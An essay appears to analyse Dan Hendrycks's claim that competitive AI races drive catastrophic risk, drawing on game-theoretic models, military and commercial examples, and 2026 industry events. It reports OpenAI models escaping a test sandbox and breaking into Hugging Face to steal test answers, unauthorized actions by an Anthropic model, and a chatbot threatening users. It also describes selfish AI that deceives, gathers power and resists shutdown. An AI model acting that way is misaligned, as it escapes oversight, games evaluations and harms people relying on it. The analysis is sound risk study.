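# Dan Hendrycks on AI races as a cause of catastrophe

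## What Hendrycks claims and the reasoning behind it

Dan Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit he founded after earning a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. His technical work includes GELU, a mathematical function used in many neural networks, and MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. The center focuses on large-scale risks to society and, according to its *Research Projects* page, does not pursue work that makes models safer only by making them more capable. In May 2023 it published a statement, signed by more than 500 academics and industry leaders, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

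An AI race, in Hendrycks's sense, is competition between states or companies in which each feels it must build and deploy AI quickly or lose its position. He argues that this pressure pushes people to release systems they know to be unsafe, and to hand AI decisions they would rather keep. The idea has predecessors. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competition could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety. Hendrycks applies similar reasoning to armies as well as firms, adds a theory of evolution among AI systems, and ranks the race above other dangers. He has made the case in these works:

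- *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), a paper arguing that competition will favour selfish AI systems.
- An essay in TIME (2023), which put the evolutionary argument to general readers.
- *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023), written with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, which sets the race among four sources of risk.
- *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024, with a 2025 date in the print edition), a textbook that adds game theory.
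- "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), which proposes that states deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.
- A call for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, made on stage in New York on 18 November 2026 and reported by Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*.

### The race as a source of risk

In the 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic AI risks by cause. Malicious use is intentional, as when someone uses an engineered pathogen to do harm. Organizational risks are accidental, like the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters. The risk from rogue AIs is internal because it comes from the system's own goals. They label the AI race "environmental/structural" because the danger comes from the situation in which people make decisions. For example, a general who wishes nobody harm, runs a careful organization and commands an AI system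 that obeys him may still automate too much because he expects the other side to do the same.

Their strongest claim comes at the end of the pages on companies, where they call a failure to coordinate and stop AI races "the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe", meaning one from which humanity could not recover. They state this as their view and give no probability for it.

Hendrycks repeated the ranking to TIME in 2023: "I think competitive pressures are the largest risk factor." He had just become safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, although his center's newsletter had warned that a new Musk venture would intensify competition. He said the warning still stood, but he expected Musk's money to make xAI a leading company and preferred to advise it. He took a salary of $1 a year and no equity. His choice resembles the problem he describes, because one person staying out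 would have done little to slow anyone down.

In the same interview, he called the corporate labs "potentially a bit of a distraction". He expected militaries to grasp what AI meant for national security, and he expected an arms race unless there was strong international coordination. He estimated an 80% chance that such a race, if it happened, would end in a catastrophe able to kill all or most of humanity. The profile doesn't explain how he reached that figure.

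### A 10% risk against a 99% risk

Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI races as a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leads to a result that is worse for all of them, as with pollution. They illustrate this with a hypothetical example about war. Military leaders estimate that giving weapons more autonomy brings a 10% chance of losing control over superhuman AI, which could mean extinction, and that refraining brings a 99% chance of losing a war. People at war often see defeat as the end of everything they are fighting for, so a rational leader may take the 10% risk.

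They cite the Cold War as evidence that leaders accept odds like these. Neither superpower wanted the standoff, yet both kept building nuclear weapons. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even.

A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much the decision depends on the leader's values. Let L be how bad the leader thinks defeat would be, and E how bad extinction would be. Refraining has an expected loss of 0.99L. If automating removes the risk of defeat, its expected loss is 0.10E. The leader automates whenever E is less than 9.9 times L. A leader who sees defeat as national death, and so puts E close to L, will readily automate. People in neutral countries face the same 10% risk of extinction without any benefit.

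If the enemy reasons the same way, and each side runs an independent 10% risk of losing control, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. This is nearly double the risk from one side alone, and neither side has gained an advantage over the other.

The 99% figure assumes that the enemy will automate, because a leader who holds back is almost sure to lose only in that case. If a side that automates alone wins, and the odds are even when both sides automate or neither does, then a leader who holds back has an even chance against an enemy who also holds back.

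- If the enemy holds back, automating replaces a 50% chance of defeat with a 10% chance of extinction. That pays when E is below 5L.
- If the enemy automates, following suit raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 19%, and lowers the chance of surviving only to be defeated from 90% to 40.5%. That pays when E is below 5.5L.

A leader who thinks extinction is less than five times as bad as defeat should automate regardless of what the enemy does. Yet both leaders would prefer that neither automated, as long as they think extinction is at least half as bad as defeat. A leader who thinks extinction is six times as bad as defeat should hold back regardless of what the enemy does, and so does not face this trap.

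### The textbook's games

The textbook illustrates this trap with the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. Police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves three. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Confessing shortens a suspect's sentence by one year if the partner stays silent and by five if the partner confesses, so it is the "dominant strategy", the best choice whatever the other does. Both therefore confess, and each serves two years more than if both had stayed silent. The result is a Nash equilibrium, because neither suspect can do better by changing course alone.

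Hendrycks then changes the payoffs by supposing that a criminal gang punishes anyone who confesses, and that the punishment is as bad as three more years in jail. A prisoner who confesses alone now faces the equivalent of three years instead of none, so each prisoner does best to stay silent if the other does. If the other confesses, confessing is still better, at the equivalent of six years rather than eight. This game is a Stag Hunt, which has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and the players' expectations of each other determine which one they reach. He suggests that regulation could similarly change what AI companies stand to gain from risky strategies.

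Repeating the game can encourage cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. Players who will meet again can punish betrayal and reward cooperation, and in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, a strategy of copying the partner's last move often won. But if both players know which round is the last, each will defect in it, and by the same logic in every round before it. Repetition can also intensify a race. Hendrycks writes that some companies held back their chatbots over safety worries, but hurried to release them after rivals released theirs and won attention and investment.

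He uses a different model, Attrition, for corporate races. Companies compete for a prize by bidding the probability of catastrophe they are willing to tolerate. The highest bidder wins unless the catastrophe happens, and everyone bears the risk. Hendrycks cites a result that two equally informed rivals will accept up to a 33% risk when the catastrophe is as bad as the prize is good. If companies value winning almost as much as survival, he reasons, they might accept a one-in-three chance of existential catastrophe. He calls this a toy model, and I would give the number no more weight than that, since a company that thought extinction ten times as bad as winning was good would accept much less risk. He seems to me more convincing when he argues that rivals who misjudge the danger will overbid, like newcomers at an auction, and that competition may favour those who underestimate it.

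Hendrycks uses the Security Dilemma to explain arms races between states. When one of two peaceful nations sees that its arsenal is behind, it builds more weapons, and the other sees this as a threat and does the same. This can happen even if neither wants a war. When there are many players, each gets a shared benefit b if the group cooperates but gives up c by doing its part, so a contributor ends up with b − c and a free rider with b. Hendrycks applies this reasoning to automated warfare and to an economy that runs without people.

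The free-rider version of the argument assumes that one player's contribution is too small to change the shared result. That assumption is reasonable for one driver's effect on the climate, but much less obviously so for frontier AI, where a handful of companies build the most capable models. One company's restraint might noticeably lower the danger to everyone, including itself.

### Grace's objection

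Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, had made a related point in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), which asked why people worried about a doom machine so rarely consider not building it. Her essay "AI Is Not an Arms Race", published in TIME in May 2023, argues that the game theory differs from that of a classic arms race, in which one side can at least hope to get ahead and win. The winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing can be the losing move even for someone who cares only about themselves. Grace compares this to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person considers sprinting because Bob might otherwise sprint, and less carefully, but if the ice breaks, everyone falls in.

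In her account, whether to race depends on how much safety going slower adds, how much one party's caution protects the rest, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, and how the others will respond. The phrase "arms race" leaves these facts out.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, restated the objection with an analogy in which cities haul wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that its enemies will get the treasure first. The fact that every city is doing this does not show that it is wise. She argues that the distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on others and giving up on coordination before trying it.

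*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, presents a simple model of this. Two sides choose whether to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The winner gains W and the loser loses W. If both build it, each is equally likely to win. Whoever builds it first loses control of it with probability p, in which case both sides lose E. If neither builds it, nothing changes. The table gives one side's expected payoffs for W = 1 and E = 9.

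| | p = 5% | p = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Build while the rival holds back | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Hold back while the rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |

When p is 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, so the game is the Prisoner's Dilemma that Hendrycks describes. The game becomes a Stag Hunt when p is 20%, because building alone is then worse than mutual restraint. The threshold between the two games is p = W/(W + E), which is 10% here. That formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose, so fear of coming second cannot by itself turn a Stag Hunt back into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

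That fear does affect how much trust restraint requires. If we extend the model as an illustration, using the 20% column, holding back is the better bet only when a side is at least about 44% confident that its rival will hold back too. That threshold rises to about 62% if losing is three times as bad as winning is good. A separate model of competing firms, summarised in the newsletter Import AI (August 2026), has a similar pattern. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, both stopping and racing are stable, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

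The models also differ on whether a second developer adds to the risk. In the post, only the winner's system matters, so once a rival is building, joining in adds no danger and is always the better response. In the 10% example with independent risks, joining in raises the total risk from 10% to 19%, so a leader who fears extinction enough should stay out even if the rival builds. Grace's thin ice analogy is closer to this second case.

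I think Grace is right that not everyone faces a Prisoner's Dilemma. A decision-maker does face one if they think loss of control is unlikely or if they have a great deal to gain personally from winning. Grace herself notes that researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care far more than the public about which company comes first. Hendrycks's conclusion can survive her objection in a weaker form, because a few people with those beliefs or stakes are enough to start a race, and their racing makes it harder for others to trust in restraint. But in that version error and private interest partly drive the race, whereas his 10% example includes only rational leaders in a bad position.

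Statements from people in the AI industry don't settle whether they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. In July 2026 Axios ran the headline "AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown". That month 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support tools for slowing down together. Players in either game could have signed it, but they would need different tools. A Prisoner's Dilemma requires penalties because each side gains by cheating, while in a Stag Hunt it may be enough that each side can check that the other has stopped.

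## How military and commercial competition erodes safety

### How officers run out of time

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a military race in which each side's automation pushes the other to automate more. Sensors on a modern battlefield produce more information than officers can read, so an army uses AI to sort it and recommend what to do, which lets its units act sooner. An enemy whose officers still read every report finds that the situation has changed by the time they decide, so it automates too. Combat gets faster again, and officers on both sides have less time to check each recommendation. Eventually they either let the system act alone or approve whatever it proposes, which is little different.

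This outcome can occur even if nobody wants it. In a fictional scenario in the paper, commanders insist for years on keeping a "human in the loop" for major decisions. Then a new weapon reduces the warning they would have of an attack, and they reluctantly let AI systems control more of the response.

The pressure to automate is greatest where a slow response means defeat, as in shooting down incoming missiles. A country whose nuclear submarines would survive a surprise attack can wait and check, because it could still retaliate. The commanders in the scenario fear losing that ability. The pressure therefore depends partly on how vulnerable a country's forces are, and governments can change that without slowing AI.

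### How a false alarm could become a war

A flash war is one that automated systems start and escalate faster than people can intervene. Suppose one country's system mistakes a sensor fault for an incoming attack and strikes back without human approval. The other country's system then detects a real attack and retaliates. After the first mistake, both systems are working as designed, so more accurate sensors on the second side would not stop the exchange.

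Governments have already considered automated retaliation. A 2014 leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. It might later have launched counterattacks without human involvement.

One of the two precedents Hendrycks and colleagues use is a false alarm in September 1983, when the Soviet early warning system reported several incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, was supposed to treat the warning as genuine, and passing it on would probably have led to a nuclear counterstrike. He correctly judged it a false alarm, later explaining that a real first strike would have involved far more than a handful of missiles. A designer could program a machine to make that check, but only by thinking of it beforehand.

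The other precedent is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and about a trillion dollars of stock value vanished in minutes. Prices soon recovered, and American regulators later found that a five-second halt in trading of a key futures contract had helped stop the sell-off. A stock exchange can stop everyone at once because everyone trades under its rules, but two countries at war have no such authority above them.

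The danger is that a false alarm like the one in Petrov's case could set off runaway automation like that in the Flash Crash. Neither event was a flash war, because a person was in charge in Petrov's case and the losses in the Flash Crash were reversible.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much human checks could reduce the risk of mistaken retaliation. If each of two rival systems has a 1% chance per year of a false alarm serious enough to trigger retaliation, the chance of at least one over 20 years is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If officers catch nine in ten false alarms, the chance that at least one goes uncaught is about 4%. But officers need time to check, and faster combat takes that time away.

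A bigger arsenal does not help prevent accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who observed that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents".

### Why war itself could become likelier

Lethal autonomous weapons can identify, target and kill people without human intervention. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a drone was probably first used in combat in Libya in March 2020, and they report that Israel used an AI-guided drone swarm in May 2021. In 2020, an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a series of virtual dogfights.

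Hendrycks's main worry about autonomous weapons is that they would make it politically easier to start wars. Leaders hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die, and public support tends to fall as casualties mount. An aggressive country that can attack without risking its troops loses one reason for restraint. Remote-controlled weapons already offer this advantage, but they need human operators and a radio link that an enemy can jam. Autonomous weapons need neither, so a country could use far more of them. Commanders could also blame a war crime on a malfunction, which would make them harder to hold to account.

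The victim of a cyberattack may also not know whom to blame. In 2015, a Russian military unit hacked Ukraine's power grid and cut off power to more than 200,000 people for several hours. Attacks that do physical damage are rare, in part because the victim may treat them as acts of war. If AI helps attackers hide, they have less reason to fear retaliation, and a victim may strike back at the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that AI might help defenders more than attackers, which would greatly reduce this danger.

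New weapons also make it harder to judge who would win. A weaker country that adopts AI quickly may believe it has overtaken a stronger one, and either country may misjudge its chances and start a war. But leaders who are unsure of winning may also decide not to fight.

### Military AI in 2026

In November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement without inspections, and it covered the launch decision but not the systems that warn of an attack. Under its terms, an officer could have four minutes to act on an AI system's assessment and still formally control the launch.

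The limits on conventional weapons are looser. The Pentagon's 2023 directive permits autonomous weapons if commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target when jamming cuts the link to the operator. This is the kind of pressure toward autonomy that Hendrycks and colleagues described.

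The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether a supplier could keep stricter limits on military use. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to operate weapons without people. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Within hours of Hegseth's declaration, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

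Hendrycks's argument partly explains this. Anthropic suffered for its restraint, and a rival was ready to take its place. But the pressure came more from a powerful customer than from the rival, and Anthropic refused to give in.

### Why a careful company loses ground

In the commercial race, a company that tests a model for longer releases it later. Meanwhile, its rival wins customers and investors, and can spend the money on computing power for its next model. The careful company must then hurry or fall further behind, even if its managers care more about safety than the rival's do.

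Competition erodes safety only if a careless rival can avoid the consequences, at least for a while. Airlines compete fiercely and rarely crash, because crashes are obvious and regulators can ground a fleet. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, contrasted airlines with AI in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026): "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures." The effect is strongest where buyers cannot judge safety or where other people bear the harm.

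### Did competition cause the disasters?

Hendrycks and colleagues support their argument with three industrial disasters, of which the Boeing 737 MAX is the most convincing. Boeing was hurrying to match a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It added software to adjust the plane's handling without adequate testing or pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. A congressional investigation in 2020 also identified pressure to compete with Airbus as a cause. The rivalry affected training because Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator time. This happened in an industry with two main manufacturers and an experienced regulator, so having few competitors and existing rules is not enough protection.

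The Ford Pinto is a more doubtful example. As imported cars took a growing share of the American market, Ford set out to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months. It placed the fuel tank near the rear bumper, where it could explode in a collision, and a jury later held the company liable. But the legal scholar Gary Schwartz argued in 1991 that the Pinto's overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars of its time. If he was right, Ford's rush explains less about the deaths than the market's general tolerance for cheap, fragile cars does.

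In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and injured up to half a million. The operator had cut spending on maintenance and training as profits fell. Competition may have contributed to the falling profits, but the operator was not racing to be first, and a company with no rivals can also lose money and cut maintenance.

The AI examples are better evidence of haste than of harm. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, chief executive Satya Nadella said, "A race starts today". Within weeks, the chatbot had threatened users. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, had written in an internal email that worrying about "things that can be fixed later" would be an "absolutely fatal error". That was reasonable for a rude chatbot, which Microsoft was able to correct after the launch. The same reasoning would be disastrous for a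 system that people could not switch off, and a company in a hurry may not know whether it has built one.

Competition pushed OpenAI and Anthropic to become more commercial. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that was meant to be free of any need for financial return. In 2019 it created a "capped-profit" structure to raise money and keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees left to found Anthropic, which also came to accept the "necessity of commercialization." The cost of building leading models drove both changes, and competition kept raising that cost. Both companies gained investors who expect a return, though neither change was an accident or directly made a model unsafe.

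The same paper's chapter on organizational risks contains counterexamples. The space race had largely faded by the time the Challenger space shuttle exploded in January 1986. The presidential commission on the disaster found that NASA had been straining to meet its own flight schedule, which shows that deadline pressure can arise without a rival. At Chernobyl, a state-run plant under no international competition, a poorly prepared night crew mishandled a safety test. In 1979, after poor maintenance and a failure to follow procedure, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, killing at least 66 people.

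These cases show that competition can cause disasters and that disasters also happen without it, but they do not show how much competition raises the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the cases because they ended badly, and give no accident rate for competitive industries to compare with the rate for monopolies or state projects.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The conduct of AI companies in 2026 is a more direct test. In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

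Anthropic's explanation of its own behaviour is very close to Hendrycks's argument. Anthropic added that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but it weakened the promise because it expected to face such a race.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has catastrophic risk under control. It does not cover a close race against a careless rival, where a promise to delay would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage and where Hendrycks expects safety to fail. The second commitment resembles the strategy of a Stag Hunt player, who holds back as long as the others do.

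In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed not only competition but also slow government action and tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had become dangerous. It noted that, according to the research organization RAND, the strictest security standard it might need was not currently possible. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause.

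Anthropic's old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without similar protections. Anthropic kept its safeguards in February and now publishes regular reports on risk. Williams and Freund had doubted that it would ever pause, and they ended up mildly in favour of the change. They still worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

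### "Pacing the Frontier"

Five months later, employees of the leading companies made a similar case in the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement did not call for any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause.

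Leaders had been making the same point for months. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. They know the pressure first-hand, but they also benefit from the claim because it excuses their companies for carrying on. Their actions that summer are better evidence than their statements.

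### Two pauses and a slowdown

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to steal the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one involving unauthorized actions by its Mythos 5 model during a British government cybersecurity test. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

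So a leading company can stop for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals to agree, which is more than one would expect from the strongest claims about competitive pressure. But both companies stopped after something had gone wrong, when they had their own reasons to find the fault. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A company also gives up much less by pausing to repair a known problem than by holding back indefinitely over a danger that has not yet appeared.

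Delaying a product is a harder test because customers notice. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that OpenAI said in August it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

The training pauses and the slower work on Astra are the best evidence against Hendrycks from 2026, because both companies gave up time that their rivals could use. The loss was limited, however, since OpenAI released Astra the month after it announced the slowdown. Competitive pressure was weak enough for a company to accept a short delay, but it is unknown whether a company could give up its place among the leaders, because none tried.

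### The September calls for a slowdown

By September, some AI researchers were denouncing the race they had worked in. Pachocki wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

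On 12 September, Amodei called for an immediate slowdown. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

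Their unilateral offers were more modest. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A company that does this gives up some secrecy but does not have to train models any more slowly. The access could still matter, because rivals who can see what the others are doing have less reason to assume the worst.

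Amodei wanted companies and governments to limit speed through coordination. He ranked possible agreements with China and other authoritarian states by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves would be hardest.

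Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action might also keep companies from cooperating on safety, even when cooperation would be beneficial. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws before addressing safety. That weakens one excuse for delay, although sharing test results is legally safer than agreeing with competitors to hold back products.

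Some critics doubted the companies' motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's plan would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic, according to Berkowitz. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. This lobbying is hard to blame on the race, because an audit that binds every company would not put OpenAI at a disadvantage to its American rivals. OpenAI did make a sacrifice, however, when it put off its share sale for the year while it continued its safety work.

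The US government was less willing to slow down than the companies were. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters", according to Axios. He reasons like the leader in Hendrycks's 10% example, who sees defeat as the end of everything. Anthropic's policy chief wanted Washington to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, so even the company asking for a slowdown wanted to protect the American lead. Unlike Bessent, Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might greatly improve safety.

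## Why competition could hand control to AI systems

### The executive who stops checking

A company can lose control of an AI system by delegating one more task at a time, without any accident or attack. In his TIME essay *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines a chief executive with a new AI assistant. At first it drafts emails and suggests purchases. It soon does this better than the staff, so the executive gives it the whole inbox and access to the company's bank accounts. After months without an error, the executive checks its work less. The executive then gives it open-ended goals, such as designing the next product or exploiting security flaws in a competitor's computers. Companies that restrict their AI are falling behind, so the executive hands over more, and eventually has little authority beyond the title.

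Months without an error are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the assistant makes a disastrous decision once in every 1,000 on average, it still has a 74% chance of getting through its first 300 decisions without one. Handling emails without error is also poor evidence that it can design products safely. The executive could wait for better evidence, but waiting puts the company at a disadvantage to its rivals.

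If every company in the story does the same, "autonomous AI corporations" end up running the economy. People might still own these companies and sign the accounts. But they would have ceded control, meaning they could in practice no longer check or reverse the systems' decisions.

People may also lose the skills they would need to take over from AI again. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives everyday examples of lost skills: many people can barely find their way around their own neighbourhood without Google Maps, and two-thirds of respondents to a 2021 survey could not spell "separate". Replacing a generation of engineers who never learned to run a power grid by hand would be much harder than relearning spelling, and in the TIME essay Hendrycks warns that switching off AI in such systems could cause more disruption than people would accept. A company could pay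 its staff to stay in practice, but it would then have higher costs than rivals that did not.

The third outcome is that AI systems take over AI research. Each generation of systems would then design the next, so people would have less influence over it. Hendrycks expects the systems least constrained by their original programmers to improve fastest and drift furthest from what those programmers intended.

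AI companies already delegate some of this work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic's assessment of the earlier Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, suggests that AI was making its researchers faster but could not yet replace them. Anthropic placed the model well below its human researchers and judged that AI research was speeding up in line with the existing trend.

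### Natural selection without biology

In the March 2023 paper, Hendrycks claims that evolution will shape AI systems as well as the companies that use them. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, trace this idea back to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. They criticise Hendrycks's conclusion but credit him with using a rigorous definition of natural selection. It comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who held that natural selection occurs in any population with three properties:

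- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Retention: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some kinds spread faster than others.

None of these conditions involves genes, and web browsers, for example, satisfy them. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and its replacement, Microsoft Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

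AI systems vary because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them and adapt general models to their own needs. New systems retain traits of earlier ones because developers reuse code, data and training methods, even when they train a model from scratch. Hendrycks uses "fitness" to mean how widely a kind of system spreads through copying, imitation and continued use. A more accurate or cheaper system usually spreads further.

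These conditions are easy to meet, and meeting them does not in itself make something dangerous. Hendrycks lists languages, car designs and musical genres among the things that evolve. AI systems differ from these because they can act in the world and could eventually manage without people. In lecture slides on the same argument, Hendrycks calls the danger "a question of degree" that depends on how much competition and variation there is.

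### Why selfish systems might spread

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own kind at people's expense, whether or not it intends to. Similarly, male lions often kill other males' cubs. They do this without malice, but it lets them mate sooner with the mother and leave more offspring.

This definition of selfishness is very broad. A translation program counts as selfish if it puts one translator out of work, even if everyone else is glad to have it. So Hendrycks needs to show that the dangerous kinds of selfish systems will spread, such as those that deceive people, gather power or resist being turned off, and not just selfish systems in general.

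Hendrycks argues that a system that only appears useful can win customers just as a useful one does. He also argues that a system with more money and influence can do more for its owner, who then has more reason to keep it. And if a company has one system that is easy to turn off and another that is entangled in its daily operations, the entangled one is more likely to survive, even if it has no survival instinct.

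In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their AI never to break the law, while less responsible ones say "don't get caught breaking the law". A system with the looser rule can do everything the law-abiding system can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. It may obey the law almost all the time and still have an advantage. Suppose stealing a trade secret is worth $1 million and carries a 10% chance of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, so the theft gains $500,000 on average. If the chance of a fine exceeds 20%, the theft loses money on average and the looser rule gives no advantage.

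Cooperation evolves in nature too, but Hendrycks doubts that it would protect people. Animals help others that can return the favour, but people would have little to offer AI systems far more capable than themselves. Animals also help their relatives if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds what the helper gives up. Hendrycks states this inequality backwards, though his conclusion follows from the correct version. AI systems would have much more in common with one another than with people, so both mechanisms could lead them to cooperate among themselves and leave people out. The point about favours applies only if AI no longer needs people.

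The history of AI gives him some support. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess in the 2010s by playing against itself, could easily have beaten Deep Blue and could also master Go, but its decisions were much harder to explain. This opacity was a side effect of developers' pursuit of better performance.

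### The Price equation

Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general description of how a trait changes from one generation to the next, but works no example with it. In its standard form the equation is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

- z is an individual's value for the trait. Here it is 1 for a selfish system and 0 for any other.
- z̄ is the average of z, which here is the share of systems that are selfish.
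- Δz̄ is the change in that share over one generation.
- w is an individual's fitness, or how many successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if selfish systems leave more successors than others.
- Δz is the difference between an individual's trait and the average trait of its own successors.
- E means the average over all individuals.

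The covariance term captures selection. The other term captures changes between a system and its successors, such as those that developers make through retraining.

Suppose that 10% of AI systems are selfish and that each leaves 1.1 successors for every one that an unselfish system leaves. Average fitness is then 1.01, and the covariance between selfishness and fitness is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.009. The selfish share rises by 0.009/1.01, or about 0.9 percentage points, in the first generation. This advantage compounds, so the share reaches about 43% after 20 generations and 93% after 50.

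If developers convert 15% of the selfish systems back in each generation, Δz is −0.15 for selfish systems and 0 for the rest.

| Converted back each generation | Selfish share after 20 generations | After 50 generations | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43% | 93% | 100% |
| 5% | 18% | 32% | 45% |
| 15% | 2% | 0.3% | 0% |

The selfish type dies out if developers convert more than 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%, of its members each generation. A larger advantage raises the threshold. If selfish systems spread twice as fast as others, developers would have to convert more than half of them each generation.

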